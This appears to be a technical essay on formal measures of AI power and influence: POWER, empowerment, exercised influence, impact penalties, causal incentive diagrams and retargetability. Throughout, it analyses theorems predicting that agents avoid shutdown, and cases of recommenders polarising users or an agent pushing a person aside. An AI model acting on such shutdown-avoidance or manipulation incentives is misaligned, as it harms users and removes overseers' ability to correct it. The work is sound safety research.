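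Thorstad's Dreamland example shows how much can depend on the choice of distribution. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' eight-state environment with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around but never leave. In each state, the agent might only count sheep. With ten such states and independent uniform rewards, a very patient agent enters Dreamland more than 70 per cent of the time. Thorstad argues that if this prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, and that if it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much the same, then counting states was not a good guide to behaviour.

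The best answer is to accept that the independent distribution is wrong for Dreamland. If an agent values all ten states equally, Dreamland is worth as much to it as a single shutdown state, and it goes to Dreamland only 24 per cent of the time. This preserves the original prediction about shutdown, but it requires knowing which states the agent would regard as alike, and the symmetry conditions do not provide that knowledge.

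## Checking the environment's symmetry and the description of its states

The copy condition assumes a given list of states and requires an exact match between two sets of options. Slightly different probabilities on one side can break the match, and a more detailed list of states can reverse which set contains a copy of the other.

### How to check for a copy

Comparing option sets directly is rarely practical, since even the eight-state example has 96 policies that differ in at least one move. Comparing single moves is easier. To show that going right from Start offers a copy of what going left offers, we swap A with C and B with D as before, and also swap the two entrances. Each of the agent's five possible moves on the left (entrance to A, entrance to B, A to itself, A to B, and B to A) then has a counterpart on the right with the same probability, so every plan on the left has a matching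 plan on the right. Turner and colleagues then look for a useful option that remains unmatched, which here is moving to D and staying there. The two conditions on where the agent can go need a separate check.

Relabelling moves visit counts from one state to another without changing the counts, which helps to rule out a copy. This gives a quick check of the earlier result about shutdown. At γ = 1/2, shutting down gives one discounted visit to Off, while going left and staying in A gives half a visit to the entrance and half a visit to A.

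Regular environments are easier to check. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a robot moves around a room containing a vase. Each position of the robot corresponds to two states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. Swapping the two versions turns any plan that is possible after the vase breaks into a plan that leaves it intact. Each position therefore has at least as much POWER with the vase intact as with it broken, for most reward distributions. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents will tend not to break the vase immediately. With independent uniform rewards, however, half of very patient agents will break it at some point, because the best long-run pattern is equally likely to involve an intact vase or a broken one.

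### Irregular randomness

Randomness breaks the copy condition only if it differs between the two sides, as when one of two otherwise identical rooms has a slippery floor.

Take the earlier fork, where going left leads to L and going right leads to a choice between R1 and R2. Suppose that the choice on the right now fails 1 per cent of the time and gives the agent the other outcome. L is certain on the left and nothing is certain on the right, so the right-hand options no longer contain a copy of the left-hand one. For a very patient agent with independent uniform rewards, the other figures hardly change:

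| | Reliable choice on the right | Choice fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy condition | holds | fails |
| POWER after going right | 0.667 | 0.663 |
| Probability that going right is optimal | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| Empowerment after going right | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |

The claim about most reward functions, however, is now false. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the agent goes right if the 0 is on L. In the other two arrangements, L gives 1 and the best choice on the right gives an average of 0.99, so the agent goes left. If the choice were reliable, those two arrangements would be ties. So in a population where nearly every agent finds two of the three outcomes equally good, about two-thirds may go left, away from the side with more empowerment.

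A weaker version of the pairing argument still works. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that each relabelled option from the left would match an option on the right if we moved at most a share ε of its probability. Moving that probability changes the option's value by at most ε. For a reward function R and its partner R′, this gives:

V_right(R′) ≥ V_left(R) − ε

V_right(R) ≥ V_left(R′) − ε

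If R favours the left by more than 2ε, R′ must favour the right. In the fork, ε is 0.01, so exceptions can occur only among reward functions that favour the left by 0.02 or less. With independent uniform rewards, these make up at most 2 per cent of reward functions, so the exceptions matter only when many agents are close to indifferent.

### What average reward leaves out

For agents that maximise average reward, only the long-run patterns have to match. A longer corridor doesn't change these patterns, and neither does a door that sometimes jams, provided the agent is sure to get through eventually. Randomness still matters if it permanently decides where the agent ends up, so the 1 per cent failure breaks the condition for these agents too. If the agent could go back and choose again, it would be sure to reach its preferred outcome eventually, and the copy would be restored.

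In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot can move reliably around three similar rooms, so its long-run patterns include three matching groups, one for each room. They left the case where groups are only "almost similar" for future work.

Two later papers relax the requirement in other ways. Turner and Tadepalli state their condition in terms of the agent's decisions instead of its options, so it covers many agents that do not act optimally. But the relabelling still has to reverse every decision that favours the smaller set. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 in the unreliable fork, no relabelling can do this, because two arrangements of these rewards favour the left and only one favours the right.

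Tarsney's permuted interiority, by contrast, can hold despite small irregularities. If the weaker position's relabelled lotteries lie well inside the stronger position's set, they stay inside when some of the probabilities change slightly. But the stronger position must give the agent influence over every outcome. An agent that has gone right in the fork can no longer reach L, so the relation does not apply. The same is true of any fork that permanently closes off some outcomes, and Turner and colleagues' theorems mainly concern such forks.

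### Splitting one outcome into two

Even an exact symmetry depends on which situations count as separate states. Suppose a very patient agent can settle either on a beach or in a forest. A more detailed description might also record whether a coin in the forest shows heads or tails. The coin may land at random and stay that way, or the agent may be able to choose which side it shows.

| Description | POWER, independent uniform rewards | Empowerment |
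|---|---|---|
| Beach or forest | 2/3 (0.667) | 1 bit |
| Forest split by a random coin | 31/48 (0.646) | 1 bit |
| Forest split by a coin the agent sets | 3/4 (0.75) | log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits |

With the random coin, the agent compares the beach's reward with the average, m, of two rewards for the forest. The beach's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so for a given m the better option is worth (1 + m²)/2 on average. The average of m² is 7/24, so POWER is 1/2 + 7/48 = 31/48. POWER falls because averaging two independent rewards makes very good and very bad forests less common, so the agent gains less from choosing. Empowerment does not change, because the coin gives no information about the agent's choice beyond what the forest already gives.

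If the agent can set the coin, it can choose among three certain outcomes, and both empowerment and POWER rise. Adding more choices of this kind can raise empowerment without limit, but POWER under uniform rewards cannot exceed 1.

Now suppose no agent cares about the coin, so heads and tails always have the same reward. POWER is then 2/3 in all three rows, but empowerment is still 1.585 bits in the last row. Whatever the agent wants, empowerment is unaffected by random detail but counts every detail the agent can control. POWER can ignore both kinds of detail, but only if states that differ just in those details always have the same reward.

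### A lamp with eight colours

Controllable detail can make a causal measure misleading. Suppose going left leads to a room with a lamp that the agent can set permanently to any of eight colours. Going right lets the agent choose between two other rooms, neither of which has a lamp. There are ten final states in all. For a very patient agent with independent uniform rewards, the results are:

| | Each of the ten states has its own reward | Rewards depend only on the room |
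|---|---|---|
| Probability that going left is optimal | 8/10 | 1/3 |
| POWER: left, right | 0.89, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.67 |
| Empowerment over full states: left, right | 3 bits, 1 bit | 3 bits, 1 bit |
| Empowerment over rooms: left, right | 0 bits, 1 bit | 0 bits, 1 bit |

If agents care only about the room, two-thirds of them go right, although full-state empowerment is three times as high on the left. POWER gives the correct order in both columns because its calculation includes the change in rewards. Empowerment doesn't use a reward distribution, so it gives the correct order in the second column only if we measure it over rooms.

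The conditions of the theorem about behaviour hold under either description, so checking them does not reveal this. With ten states, the eight colours contain a copy of the two rooms on the right. With three states, the two rooms on the right contain a copy of the single room on the left. The set of reward functions being counted differs between the two descriptions. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for the lamp room, whatever the colour, and 0 for the other rooms. Swapping the red lamp with one of the rooms on the right produces a reward function that gives 0 for red and 1 for the other seven colours, so it no longer depends only on the room. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly require the rearranged reward functions to remain among those under consideration, and this one does not.

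If some agents in a population care about colour and value all ten states independently, while the rest value only the rooms, most agents go left once the first group exceeds about 36 per cent. Thorstad's Dreamland raises the same difficulty for empowerment. An agent that can move freely among ten states has 3.3 bits of empowerment even if all ten consist of counting sheep, compared with 1 bit in the right-hand room of the original example.

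So choosing the outcome variable in a causal definition means making some assumptions about rewards. To predict behaviour from empowerment, we need a variable that records the differences agents might care about and leaves out those they would ignore. POWER requires more, because we must also specify how much agents care about each difference. Even so, in the lamp example the choice of variable determines which side has more power.

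### Sensors and states

Empowerment researchers have long treated the outcome variable as a choice. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that some early work equated an agent's sensor readings with the state of the whole world. If the sensors register only location, empowerment measures only the agent's influence on its future location. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count. Selecting every part gives empowerment over the full state.

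Klyubin and colleagues showed that an agent's empowerment can depend on what it senses. They calculated five-step empowerment in a grid with a box at its centre, for an agent that could move in four directions or stay put. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, every position had the same empowerment. Sensing the box did not change what the agent could do, but it raised the empowerment of positions near the box, because routes to the same square could leave the box in different places. When the box was fixed, positions near it had lower empowerment because it blocked the way, and sensing it made no difference.

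An agent's sensors can also record too much detail. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) measured the influence of AI agents that read and write text. Two differently worded sentences can describe the same position in a grid, so the researchers defined their measure over the underlying states, not the text. Random variation in wording, like the random coin in the forest, should not affect the true value. It does affect estimates based on counting, because each wording counts as a separate state and appears only rarely. When the researchers introduced paraphrases into a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, direct counting produced much larger errors than their method, which gives sentences with similar meanings similar numerical representations.

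The best way to describe states depends on the purpose. If an agent's goals depend only on what it observes, its observations are a reasonable starting point for predicting what it will do. But they can leave out effects that matter to people. For example, an agent that pushes a box it can't sense has no sensor-based empowerment over the box, even if the box ends up blocking a fire exit.

### How far the agent's design settles the matter

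If anyone could split states at will, we could learn little about real systems from the theorems. Turner discusses two objections of this kind in the essay *MDPs are not subjective*. One concerns a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, each sequence of actions leads to a different state, and the environment becomes a regularly branching tree in which every state has the same POWER. Empowerment would also be equal everywhere, so a prisoner with such a blog would have as much of it as anyone else.

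The other objection is that what looks to us like one state might really be a million different states. Pac-Man being killed by the red ghost could then count as a huge number of different endings, and most reward functions would favour dying.

Turner replies that the agent's design rules out such inventions, because its designers decide how it encodes observations and actions. If its next observation depends only on its current observation and action, those encodings and the rules of the game determine the whole model. Saying that the ghost stands for "5 googolplex" states is then a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. If it were true, designers could write reward functions that distinguished between all those endings, and Turner accepts that optimal agents would then tend to die at once.

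This is a good answer to the ghost objection, and it also gives empowerment a non-arbitrary outcome variable: the observations that the agent's encoding can distinguish. It doesn't solve the problem of the lamp. A robot with a colour camera can distinguish eight colours, so by Turner's criterion the model has ten final states. Designers could reward each colour differently, but they may have no reason to. The encoding determines which reward functions are possible, but we still need to know which are likely. Anyone predicting the behaviour of a system that hasn't been built yet also has to guess its encoding.

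Turner and Tadepalli analyse the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using both fine and coarse descriptions of its states. First they let the reward depend on the exact screen the agent sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room, because the score, the items it carries and its surroundings can all vary. The reward functions that favour leaving therefore outnumber those that favour staying by roughly the ratio of the number of screens possible after leaving to the number possible after staying. They then let the reward depend only on the items the agent carries. If the agent can explore three more rooms, the only relevant items are a key in the first room and a sword farther on. If the two items have different positive values, swapping those values turns any preference for staying into a preference for leaving. This guarantees only that leaving is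 favoured at least as often as staying, even though the game is the same.

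## Testing exercised influence and incentives to control variables

Exercised influence, unlike POWER and empowerment, depends on what the agent actually does. To put a number on it, we can compare the probabilities of the final states under the agent's policy with their probabilities under a stated default:

Exercised influence = ½ Σ |P(s | the agent's policy) − P(s | the default)|

The result is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no state in common. If a bridge would collapse 20 per cent of the time by default and the agent raises this to 90 per cent, its exercised influence on the bridge is 0.7.

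Comparing distributions leaves out changes that nobody could predict. An agent that shakes a dice cup once more changes the result five times out of six, but not the probability of any result, so its exercised influence on the roll is zero. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of ways to limit an AI system's side effects, Naiff and Goel (2023) give the example of lifting a finger, which can alter the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. They argue that a measure of impact should count only predictable effects.

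### Choosing a default

The choice of default matters a great deal when designing impact measures, which penalize an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires. Naiff and Goel compare several defaults, and each causes problems when used in a penalty.

If the default is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to reverse changes that people or natural processes make. Researchers call this interference.

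If an agent is penalized for departing from a default in which it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) illustrates this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back to avoid the penalty. This is called offsetting, and it isn't always bad. Naiff and Goel note that a robot that opens a door on its way to fetch groceries should close it again.

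A third approach compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and looks ahead to see what would follow if the agent did nothing afterwards. This removes the reason to put the vase back. If we record only whether the vase ends up broken, the three defaults give these scores:

| What the agent does | Vase | Compared with the starting state | Compared with never acting | Each action compared with doing nothing at that moment |
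|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off the belt | Intact | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes it off, then puts it back | Broken | 1 | 0 | 1 for each action |

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that inaction can be unsafe. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car entering a bend. For a system like this, the policy it was already following may be a better default than inaction.

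The agent's absence is another possible default, and it differs from inaction because other people may respond to an agent that does nothing. The mafia godfather in the earlier example has no exercised influence if the default is inaction, but a great deal if the default is his absence.

### Why the ranking does not carry over

Even with a fixed default, exercised influence fails all three conditions that would let the theorem's conclusion about power carry over to it. It depends on the agent's policy as well as the agent's options. It also depends on how states are labeled, because the default picks out particular states.

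Exercised influence can also fall when the agent gains an option. Suppose the default outcome is worth 0 to the agent and its only alternative guarantees an outcome worth 0.5. The agent takes the alternative and has an exercised influence of 1. Now suppose it can also choose a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 40 per cent chance of the default. The gamble is worth 0.6, so the agent takes it, and its exercised influence drops to 0.6.

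Measuring the *most* influence the agent could exercise under any policy only partly repairs the measure. This potential influence depends only on the agent's options and the default, and it never falls when the agent gains an option, but it still depends on labels. In the earlier fork, where going left leads to L and going right leads to a choice between R1 and R2, let the default be a coin toss between R1 and R2. Going left makes L certain, which gives an influence of 1. Going right lets the agent make either R1 or R2 certain, which gives at most 1/2. The right side therefore gives the agent less potential influence, even though it has more options and they contain a copy of the left side's.

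If we measure differences between distributions by Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, potential influence is the radius of the agent's option set around the default. Empowerment is the smallest radius of that set around any centre, so potential influence is never less than empowerment.

### How often agents leave the default

Although the ranking fails, we can still prove something about behaviour. Suppose a very patient agent can settle permanently in any one of k states, and one of these is the default. If the states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the default is best with probability 1/k, so:

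Probability that the optimal policy departs from the default = (k − 1)/k

This is 1/2 for two states, 2/3 for three and 9/10 for ten.

The average exercised influence of these agents is also (k − 1)/k, even if the default is a lottery over the k states. If the default gives state i probability qᵢ, an agent that makes state i certain has an exercised influence of 1 − qᵢ. The agent is equally likely to choose each state, and the qᵢ add up to 1, so the average is 1 − 1/k. Exercised influence depends on the agent's policy and the default, but its average over independent goals depends only on the number of options.

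Turner and colleagues' eight-state example has four states in which the agent can stay for ever (Off, A, C and D), so the formula gives 75 per cent. The exact figure is 76 per cent, because a few agents do best by alternating between A and B. This figure is the same whether the default is shutting down or settling in C, although an agent in C can choose what happens next, unlike an agent in Off.

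The result is closely related to Corollary 6.14 in Turner and colleagues, the earlier result that agents maximising average reward tend not to settle in any given state. If we take that state to be the default, the corollary implies that these agents tend to depart from the default. The corollary is more general than the formula because it holds for most members of every orbit and does not need independent rewards.

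It is also weaker, because it counts a tie as optimal on both sides. Suppose there are three lasting states with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Some state other than the default is optimal in all three arrangements of these rewards, while the default is optimal in two, so the corollary holds. But an agent that leaves the default only when it gains by leaving will leave in one arrangement out of three. If most agents have rewards like these, with most states tied for best, and break ties by staying in the default, then most agents will stay there.

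Neither result shows that agents prefer larger effects. Suppose an agent can leave a valley as it is, plant one tree in it or flood it. If the rewards for these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is best a third of the time. Two-thirds of agents change the valley, but half of those only plant a tree. Using a measure of distance that scores the flood higher than the tree would not make any agent more likely to choose the flood.

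The results also don't show that agents gain abilities. Suppose an agent is in a hall with nine doors, each leading to a room with no way out. It can stay in the hall or settle in any of the rooms, so there are ten lasting states and it has log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of empowerment. If the default is to stay, 90 per cent of very patient agents leave the hall, and all of them end up with no empowerment. The corollary applies to the hall as it does to Off. Avoiding shutdown preserves an agent's options because shutdown would remove them all, which most defaults would not do.

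### Using power to keep things as they are

With a million lasting states, one agent in a million likes the default best. That agent has about 20 bits of empowerment but no exercised influence if the default continues without any help.

Sometimes a state of affairs lasts only because a powerful agent maintains it. Suppose a system uses a flood barrier to keep a town dry every year, and the town would flood in 70 per cent of years if the system did nothing. The system's exercised influence is 0 when measured against the starting state, in which the town is dry, and 0.7 when measured against inaction.

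Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a similar case involving a system that recommends online content. Suppose political content creators are drawing users towards extremism, and the designers want the system to protect users' opinions by suppressing this material. They could penalise any difference between users' opinions and a chosen baseline. But Carey observes that this penalty gives the system an incentive to control users' opinions to keep them close to the baseline. The system then exercises a lot of control to achieve what is, by one natural measure, very little impact.

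### Causal influence diagrams

To state precisely when an agent has an incentive to control something, researchers draw the agent's situation as a graph. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use three kinds of node:

- A decision node is something the agent chooses.
- A chance node is a feature of the world that the agent doesn't choose directly.
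- A utility node is something the agent tries to maximise.

An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides. A full model adds a function or a set of probabilities for every node except the decisions, because the graph alone does not show the size or sign of any influence. A single decision node can stand for the choice of a whole policy, so these diagrams can also represent a Markov decision process.

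Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such models to define two concepts. A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could expect more utility by also choosing how X responds to its causes. Writing π for a policy and g for a new rule governing X, the condition is:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U with rule g for X]

The agent may have no way of getting this control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit from its opponent resigning immediately, even if the program could do nothing to cause this.

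An instrumental control incentive requires ability as well. X has one if, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X alone responded as though the agent had made some other decision d:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

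Everitt, Carey and colleagues use a content recommender as an example. The posts it shows are the decision, and the user's clicks are the utility. The posts influence clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions. Those later opinions depend partly on the user's original opinions, which the posts come too late to affect.

We can add some invented numbers. The user starts out moderate. Calm posts leave the user's opinions alone, while angry posts polarise 60 per cent of moderate users and leave polarised users polarised. The average number of clicks depends on the posts and on the user's later opinions:

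| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 4 | 3 |
| Angry posts | 3 | 8 |

Calm posts get 4 clicks on average. Angry posts get 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, so the optimal recommender shows angry posts. To test for an instrumental control incentive on later opinions, we keep the angry posts but let opinions develop as they would have under calm ones. The user then stays moderate and clicks only 3 times, so half of the recommender's clicks depend on its influence over opinions.

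| Variable | Expected clicks if the recommender could also set it | Expected clicks if it alone responded as it would to calm posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | 8 | 6 (no change, so no incentive) |
| Later opinions | 8 | 3 |
| Clicks | 8 | 4 |

All three variables have positive value of control, because the recommender gets only 6 clicks without such control. Of these, only later opinions and clicks have an instrumental control incentive.

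Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that the graph alone shows where these incentives are possible. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Value of control requires only a chain from X to the utility that remains after we delete the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot help the agent.

An example from *Incentives from a causal perspective* shows why the deletion matters. A man decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and noticing whether the newspaper has arrived. The newspaper could affect the grass only through his decision, and a good decision ignores it, so he has no reason to want control over the newspaper. He might like to control the weather, but he has no instrumental control incentive on it because watering the lawn does not change it.

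### What it means for a graph to admit an incentive

A graph admits an incentive if at least one set of functions and probabilities that fits the graph produces it. The recommender's graph admits an incentive to control opinions, and the numbers above produce one. If the number of clicks depended only on the posts, the same graph would still fit, but there would be no such incentive. A graph can therefore show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. Everitt, Carey and colleagues add that it doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and according to Carey, nobody has yet worked out how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it.

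This claim requires only one suitable model, unlike a claim about most reward functions. We can choose both the environment's probabilities and the rewards to construct that model.

Suppose, as a simple case, that a very patient agent settles in one of k states with independent rewards from the same continuous distribution. If k is at least 2, any other choice would almost certainly have given a different reward, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the final state with probability 1. This result is stronger than the one about departing from defaults, but we can learn little about power from it, because an agent with two options has the incentive just as surely as an agent with a thousand. The result also depends on the reward distribution. In the earlier example of a lamp with eight colours, no agent has an incentive to control the colour if rewards depend only on the room.

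An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable that it does not influence. Suppose polarised users click on angry posts only 4 times instead of 8. Angry posts then get 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 clicks, so the recommender does better with calm posts, which get 4. If it kept showing calm posts but opinions responded as they would to angry ones, clicks would fall to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The recommender therefore has an incentive to keep the user moderate, but it has no exercised influence if calm posts are the default.

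An agent's incentive to control a variable can also depend on its other decisions. In an example from Carey, a lock opens when both of its digits are 9. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever it does next.

Carey also shows that whether a system has an incentive to control a variable can depend on how we draw the diagram. Some learning systems estimate each action's reward and take the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the actual reward, the resulting state lies on a chain from decision to utility, so an incentive to control it is possible. If the utility node is the estimate, that state is off the chain and counts as a side effect. The machine and its behaviour are identical in both cases. Option sets don't have this problem, because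 they describe what the agent can bring about and don't depend on an assumption about what it is trying to maximise.

### Free control and costly control

Extra control can't lower an optimal agent's expected utility if the agent gives up nothing to get it. An agent that gains the ability to choose how X responds to its causes can keep the rule X already followed, so its best option is at least as good as before. Tarsney's result about a position that offers all the lotteries of another position and at least one more starts from the same observation.

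Control may not be worth having if an agent must give something up to get it. In the first version of the recommender example, control over original opinions would raise average clicks from 6 to 8, so it is worth at most 2 clicks. A recommender that gave up 3 clicks to get this control would average 5, fewer than the 6 it gets without it.

We can also ask how many agents would pay. Suppose an agent is about to settle in one outcome but can pay a cost c for a free choice among that outcome and n others. All the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows what they are. It gains by paying if the best of the other outcomes beats the present one by more than c. The probability of this is:

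1 − c − (1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1)

| Cost of control | Share of agents who gain, one extra outcome | Share of agents who gain, nine extra outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 24.5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 40% |

The top row matches (k − 1)/k for both two and ten outcomes. When control carries no penalty, the remaining agents lose nothing by accepting it. With one extra outcome, most agents should refuse control if it carries any penalty. With nine extra outcomes, most agents still gain at a penalty of 0.3, so a large increase in options can outweigh a substantial penalty.

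The argument about free control also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour in response. *Incentives from a causal perspective* notes that extra information can lower an agent's expected utility when other agents are present, because an adversary who knows about it may act more cautiously. Extra control could lower expected utility in the same way.

### Removing the incentive without removing the ability

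Designers can remove an instrumental control incentive by changing what they train a system to maximise. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this for variables that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for, such as people's political beliefs. Designers choose a default action and estimate how the variable would develop if the agent took it. They then score every action as if the variable had developed that way, so an action's effects through the variable don't change its score.

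If the default in the recommender example is calm posts, the user counts as moderate whatever the system does, so calm posts score 4 and angry posts score 3. The system switches to calm posts, although it is just as able to polarise users as before.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective that treats the person as still standing there takes the long path. If this agent sometimes acts at random and accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path, because it no longer has to use the person as a means of opening the route.

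The two agents have the same options. Each can decide whether the person ends up in the river, which is 1 bit of control over the person's position, and both have the same POWER and empowerment in this environment. They behave differently because the second agent's policy is optimal for an imagined environment in which pushing the person does not open the short path. To predict its behaviour from the power-seeking theorems, we would have to check the symmetry conditions in that imagined environment instead of the real one.

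Without the incentive, an agent may still influence the sensitive variable as a side effect. Suppose moderate users click on angry posts 5 times instead of 3. Angry posts now score 5 even when the system treats everyone as moderate, while calm posts score 4. The system therefore shows angry posts and polarises 60 per cent of its users, although it has no incentive to polarise anyone. Carey calls this tendency an impact incentive. It is present when every optimal policy shifts a variable by more than some threshold from its value under a baseline policy, whether or not the shift helps the agent. A graph admits an impact incentive if the variable and the utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no chain connects them.

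The method therefore protects people only if the sensitive variable is stable, which Farquhar and colleagues take to mean that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Designers also need to know how the variable would have developed under the default. Beyond a single time step, they generally can't learn this from experiments without further assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Recommenders trained with path-specific objectives changed users' preferences less than ordinary ones did, with little loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the recommendations were completely random.

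## Replacing optimal agents with trained ones

The theory assumes that agents act optimally both when it predicts their behaviour and when it measures their ability. The theorems predict behaviour by counting the reward functions that make an action optimal. To measure ability, POWER averages the value of the best available policy, and empowerment assumes the most informative mix of actions. An agent that falls short of optimality, as most trained systems do, might still tend to go where it has more options, but these measures might count options that it will never find.

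### Predicting agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. Take any procedure that turns a parameter into a choice. The parameter might be a reward function, and the procedure might be a planner, a training algorithm or a roll of the dice. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks something from a set of outcomes A when its parameter is θ. A rearrangement φ of the parameter retargets the procedure from A to another set B if, for every θ under consideration:

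f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ)

Suppose that n different rearrangements each turn any parameter that favours A into one that favours B, that the resulting parameters all remain under consideration, and that different rearrangements never produce the same parameter, even from different parameters that favour A. Each parameter that favours A then yields n parameters that favour B, and no two yield the same one. So in every orbit, the parameters that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1.

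The simplified Pac-Man example, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for the ghost, the cherry and the apple in some order, shows how little this depends on rationality. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(utility). It therefore picks death 99.3 per cent of the time if death is worth 10, and 0.7 per cent of the time if death is worth 5. Six ways of choosing give these counts over the six arrangements:

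| How the agent picks an outcome | Survival favoured | Death favoured | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all three outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every rule except the last is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli describe the fourth rule as favouring survival in two-thirds of arrangements, like the first three, but by their own figures it does so in one-third and ties in the rest. The theorem still holds for this rule because no arrangement favours death. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a general version of the theorem for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided the relabellings leave the agent's complete set of options unchanged.

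An agent that tries to do as badly as possible thus survives as often as one that tries to do well. If the utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, an agent following any rule that treats the three outcomes alike and always picks one of them survives two-thirds of the time on average. The tendency arises because the agent survives in two of the three outcomes, not because it pursues a goal skillfully. Skill still matters, because an agent can choose among outcomes only if it can reach them.

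What the parameter redirects also matters. Turner and Tadepalli contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. In the earlier fork, with one lasting outcome on the left and two on the right, an agent goes right half the time if it picks a doorway by tossing a coin, and two-thirds of the time if it picks one of the three outcomes at random.

Retargeting single actions can even lead agents away from power. Suppose an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. Reward functions that favour one of the other four moves outnumber those that favour climbing down by at least four to one, so most agents that take the move with the highest immediate reward die at once.

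A whole training process can count as the procedure, with a reward function as its input and a trained agent as its output. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the required property holds for a simple learner that tries out first moves, sometimes at random, and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. DQN, an algorithm for learning Atari games, lacks the property when the choice is between staying in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* and leaving it. It explores so poorly that it never learns to leave, whatever the reward.

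Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable, because an algorithm is good partly when designers can apply it to many tasks. This is plausible, but the theorem's condition is hard to check for a large training run. Turner has also argued that reward shapes a network during training but doesn't necessarily become the trained network's goal.

Neither the definition of retargetability nor the proof contains a measure of power. Turner and Tadepalli introduce power afterwards, by interpreting the larger set as the one that keeps more options open. For Pac-Man, this interpretation also fits a causal definition of power, since survival leaves a choice between two outcomes (1 bit of empowerment) and death leaves no choice (0 bits).

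### Goals that fit the training

Retargetability doesn't determine which parameters an agent is likely to have. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) narrows the possibilities to goals consistent with training. A reward function is in this training-compatible set if the trained agent's action is optimal under it in every state the agent visited during training.

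Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The training-compatible goals include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a state it has never visited. One action shuts it down, and every other action leads only to other new states. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, that this goal was drawn at random from the training-compatible set, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent is patient.

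The proof swaps the reward for being shut down with the reward of a state that the agent can revisit forever. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so if its discounted number of visits to the other state can exceed 1, the swap turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay permanently meets this condition if it is at most 22 steps away. With n such states, goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1, so they make up at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour either.

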